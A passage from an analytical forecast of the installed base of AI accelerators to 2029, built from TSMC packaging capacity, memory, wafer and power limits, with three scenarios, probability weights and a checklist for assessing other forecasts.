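| Supply responds within a known time: three years | Not at all | TSMC refused to build for miners and is building for AI |
| Orders turn into hardware | Partly | Buyers over-order in any shortage, but AI's largest buyers can afford what they order |
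| The trend continues | Partly | Growth rates fitted during a boom mislead in both markets, but AI's total revenue has no fixed limit |

The mining evidence on how much supply can grow within a year applies only partly to AI. Graphics-card makers could hardly raise output in that time, but TSMC can raise AI chip output by adding packaging lines, if memory makers keep up.

The Merge has no close counterpart in AI. Ethereum's developers ended all mining on their network with a single rule change, and no one can do that to AI as a whole. But governments can block sales of one product in one country, as the United States did with Nvidia's H20 in China, so possible new export controls, like the Merge, call for two forecasts, one with the change and one without.

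## Building a supply forecast step by step

When customers cut their orders, shipments fall at once, but the installed base responds more slowly. Suppose the base starts at 100 and owners retire 10% of it each year. Over the next three years, chipmakers ship 100, 150 and 225 if nobody cuts back, but 100, 75 and 75 if customers cut back after the first year.

| Year | Shipments, no cut | Base | Shipments, with cut | Base | Difference in base |
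|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 190 | 100 | 190 | 0% |
| 2 | 150 | 321 | 75 | 246 | −23% |
| 3 | 225 | 514 | 75 | 296 | −42% |

In the second year the cut halves shipments but leaves the base only 23% smaller than it would have been, because most of the chips were already in it. The difference nearly doubles in the third year even though orders have stopped falling. Because the base keeps growing, someone looking at it a year after the cut could easily conclude that the cut had done little harm.

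### The base at the end of 2026

The most detailed public figures are quarterly. Epoch AI's estimates for each chip add up to 2.7 million H100e sold in the first quarter of 2025, 3.0 million in the second and 3.9 million in the third. For the fourth, Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's sales at 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the total, which implies a total of 4.5 million. That makes about 14 million for the year. Adding earlier years brings the total to 21 million by the end of 2025, close to the 20 million that Epoch AI usually quotes.

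If additions grow 2.5-fold a year, they grow 26% a quarter. Starting from 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, additions would be 5.7, 7.1, 9.0 and 11.3 million in the four quarters of 2026. That adds up to 33 million for the year and brings the total sold to 54 million by year-end.

Two checks are available. Google's chips made up 22% of the last quarter of 2025. If they had the same share when Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, the total was about 9.3 million, very near the 9.0 million from the trend. The other check fits less well. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 large data centres, running or under construction, amount to 12 million H100e and about 27% of deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of 44 million in July, against 34 million from the trend. Since the 12 million includes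 unfinished sites, the percentage probably mixes two different counts, and I would not move the base for it. (If only 9 million were running, the figures would agree.)

If additions only doubled in 2026, the total would be 49 million H100e, and if the stock tripled again it would be 63 million. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips have 90% intervals of about a factor of 1.5 either way, though some of those errors cancel in a total. A fair starting point is 54 million H100e sold, with a range of 45 to 65 million. About 43 million would be running if installation takes one quarter, and 34 million if it takes two.

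### 2027: packaging and memory

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures come from its suppliers. Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), relaying a Taiwanese report, puts capacity at 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, up from an original plan of 110,000. The target for the end of 2027 is about 200,000, though optimists expect 240,000 to 260,000. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), written two months later, gives the 260,000 figure for 2028 instead, which is consistent with the 200,000 target for 2027.

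Packaging starts about eight weeks before a chip is sold, so chips sold in a calendar year use packaging from roughly the twelve months to the end of October. Interpolating linearly between the year-end figures gives the number of wafers for that period.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity at year-end (wafers a month) | 70,000 | 130,000 | 200,000 | 260,000 |
| Wafers for chips sold that year (millions) | 0.58 | 1.08 | 1.84 | 2.64 |
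| H100e per wafer | 24 | 31 | 40 | 52 |
| Shipments (millions of H100e) | 14 | 33 | 73 | 136 |

Computing power per packaged wafer rose about 25% in 2026. Dean's trend for performance per unit of chip area was 35%, and the table uses 30% a year from here. Better yields can hardly help, because they are already above 98% (Chen 2026, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*).

Orders for new tools can still change the 2027 figure, but only for a few more months. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports that tools take seven to nine months or more to arrive, so one ordered after March 2027 will probably come too late to help make any chip sold that year.

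Memory supply could lower the cap. Nvidia's B300 carries about 114 gigabytes per H100e, so 73 million H100e would need 8.3 billion gigabytes. At $15 a gigabyte, the $35 billion memory market of 2025 amounted to about 2.3 billion gigabytes. Memory makers would have to increase output 1.9-fold a year for two years, which is how fast their sales grew by value in 2025. If output grew only 1.6-fold a year, there would be enough memory for 52 million H100e.

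Processor wafers are no longer plentiful either. At the same 30% annual gain, 73 million H100e would take about 1.2 million advanced wafers, three times what AI designers used in 2025. Chen (2026) found in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC was short of 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and packaging capacity in the third quarter of 2026.

The power supply affects how many of these chips can run. Epoch AI's ratings imply about 550 watts per H100e for the B300 and 410 for Google's TPUv7, and a data centre draws roughly twice its chips' rating. At those rates, the chips sold in 2027 would need 60 to 80 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts all AI computing in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts, so the power supply would have to roughly double in a year unless the new chips are much more efficient. Chips delivered in 2027 may well wait longer than a quarter to be switched on.

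### 2028 and 2029: factories already announced

The packaging figures imply a cap of 136 million H100e in 2028. Nobody has published a packaging target for 2029, so the cap for that year has to be based on wafer production. Chipmakers produced about 3.35 million advanced wafers for 2025. TSMC has since announced four more 3-nanometre plants, two in Tainan and one each in Arizona and Japan. If each makes 20,000 wafers a month, the capacity of the Nanjing factory, they will add about 1 million a year, for a total of 4.3 million.

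AI designers used about 12% of the advanced wafers made for 2025. Reaching the 2028 figure would take 40% of that year's larger total. If they could get half of the advanced wafers in 2029, and computing power per wafer kept growing 30% a year, they could ship 218 million H100e.

The 4.3 million figure is too high if the newest plants are still building up to full output in 2029, as Wei's schedule suggests. It is too low if phone makers move to the 2-nanometre process and free older lines. *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) describes TSMC expanding 2-nanometre production at several factories at once.

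### Retirements

If chips last four years, those sold in 2023, 2024 and 2025 leave the base in 2027, 2028 and 2029. They make up 2%, 4% and 6% of the base at the start of those years, so a flat 5% annual retirement rate is close enough, and a bit cautious. Doubling it to 10% would lower the 2029 total by under 5% if supply keeps growing, and by 7% after a cut in orders.

Epoch AI also found that older generations of Nvidia chips make up less than half of cumulative computing power about four years after their introduction. Their share falls because newer chips add to the total, so it doesn't show when owners switch the old ones off.

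### Three cases to the end of 2029

Each year's base is 95% of the previous one plus shipments. The supply-limited case uses the shipments worked out above.

In the second case, customers cut their orders during 2027. Chips already in production still ship, so makers deliver 70% of the supply-limited figure that year. In 2028 and 2029 they deliver 30% of each year's figure, the low end of the second-year range from the gaming backtests. If a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, buyers in 2028 would spend about a quarter less on chips than in 2026.

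In the third case, factories respond faster. Packaging reaches 250,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, computing power per wafer grows 35% a year, and AI designers get half of the advanced wafers in 2028 and two-thirds in 2029. Packaging would have to reach nearly 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028, a third more than the reported plan, so companies other than TSMC would probably have to do some of the packaging.

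All figures are in millions of H100e, with ranges in brackets.

| Case | Shipments 2027, 2028, 2029 | Base, end of 2027 | Base, end of 2028 | Base, end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-limited growth | 73, 136, 218 | 124 (105–145) | 254 (190–320) | 459 (300–620) |
| Cut in orders in 2027 | 51, 41, 65 | 102 (85–120) | 138 (105–175) | 196 (130–265) |
| Faster factory response | 84, 188, 338 | 135 (115–155) | 317 (235–395) | 639 (415–860) |

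The ranges widen from ±15% to ±35%. These widths are a judgement, but if the growth estimate is wrong by 10% a year in the same direction, the third year's shipments will be off by a third.

Extending the 2.5-fold trend would give 835 million H100e by the end of 2029, more than the central figure even in the fastest case. Assuming a 30% gain a year, the 2029 shipments alone would need about 5.1 million advanced wafers, more than all the wafers counted above.

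### How likely each case is

Nvidia went through two busts in the eight years from 2018 to 2025, which suggests a 25% chance of one starting in any given year. Two busts are a small sample, and cryptocurrency miners contributed to both.

Financing is a reason to go higher. According to Epoch AI's data-centre page, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to pass their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. This matters because, by Epoch AI's calculation, those five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of the largest orders also depend on outside lenders. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Apollo and Blackstone are to help finance more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion paid for a one-gigawatt deployment, and at that price 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion.

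Some orders are also firmer than others. Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* lists 5 gigawatts of chips for Anthropic in 2027, 10 more the year after, and over 5 for OpenAI in fiscal 2028. But OpenAI's contractual commitment for 2027 was 1.3 gigawatts, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

Current demand makes a cut less likely. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) put that spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The backlog of orders would also absorb the first cancellations. On balance, the estimated probability of a cut in 2027 is 30%.

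The faster response has an estimated probability of 15%. TSMC ended both 2025 and 2026 with about 17–18% more packaging capacity than planned, so it could plausibly beat its target again. But a faster response also requires extra memory, wafers and power to arrive together, along with the funding to pay for them. The remaining 55% goes to supply-limited growth.

These probabilities describe 2027. If the chance of a cut is also 30% in both 2028 and 2029, the other two cases have only about even odds of reaching the end of 2029 without one. The spending required is a good reason to expect a cut by then. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. The supply-limited case would need about three times as much in 2029 if chips get 30% more cost-effective each year.

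A cut starting in 2028 would leave the supply-limited base at 268 million, and one starting in 2029 at 394 million. Weighting all these paths gives a median of roughly 350 million H100e at the end of 2029, with an 80% range of 170 to 570 million.

### A checklist for someone else's forecast

Dean's forecast of April 2025 is a convenient one to try the questions on.

1. **What does it count?** Dean includes any chip at least about a quarter as efficient as an H100. Check also whether the total means chips delivered or chips running, which at the end of 2026 differ by 11 to 20 million H100e.

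2. **Which price did it use?** Dean needed a price only for Microsoft's budget. The world total came from factory output, so a wrong price would not have affected it. In a forecast built from budgets, the assumed fall in price matters most.

3. **Which input did it cap?** Dean capped packaging and memory but not wafers, which the shortages of autumn 2026 suggest was slightly too optimistic. A forecast with no cap at all is a trend line.

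4. **What did it assume about orders?** Dean's new compute rises every year. Anyone using such a forecast should add a case with a cut, and ask how many of the orders behind it are contracts.

5. **What did it assume about lifetimes?** Dean's implied retirement rate drops to zero in 2027, which would matter a lot only in a slump.

6. **What evidence would change it?** For Dean, it was TSMC's packaging capacity. For the three cases here, sales of under 9 million H100e in the last quarter of 2026 would mean that growth had stalled, and would lower every figure. Falling one-year rents for H100s, or purchases that Nvidia postpones to a later fiscal year, would raise the chance of a cut. Packaging tools ordered by March 2027 for well over 200,000 wafers a month would favour the faster case, provided memory makers were expanding as quickly.
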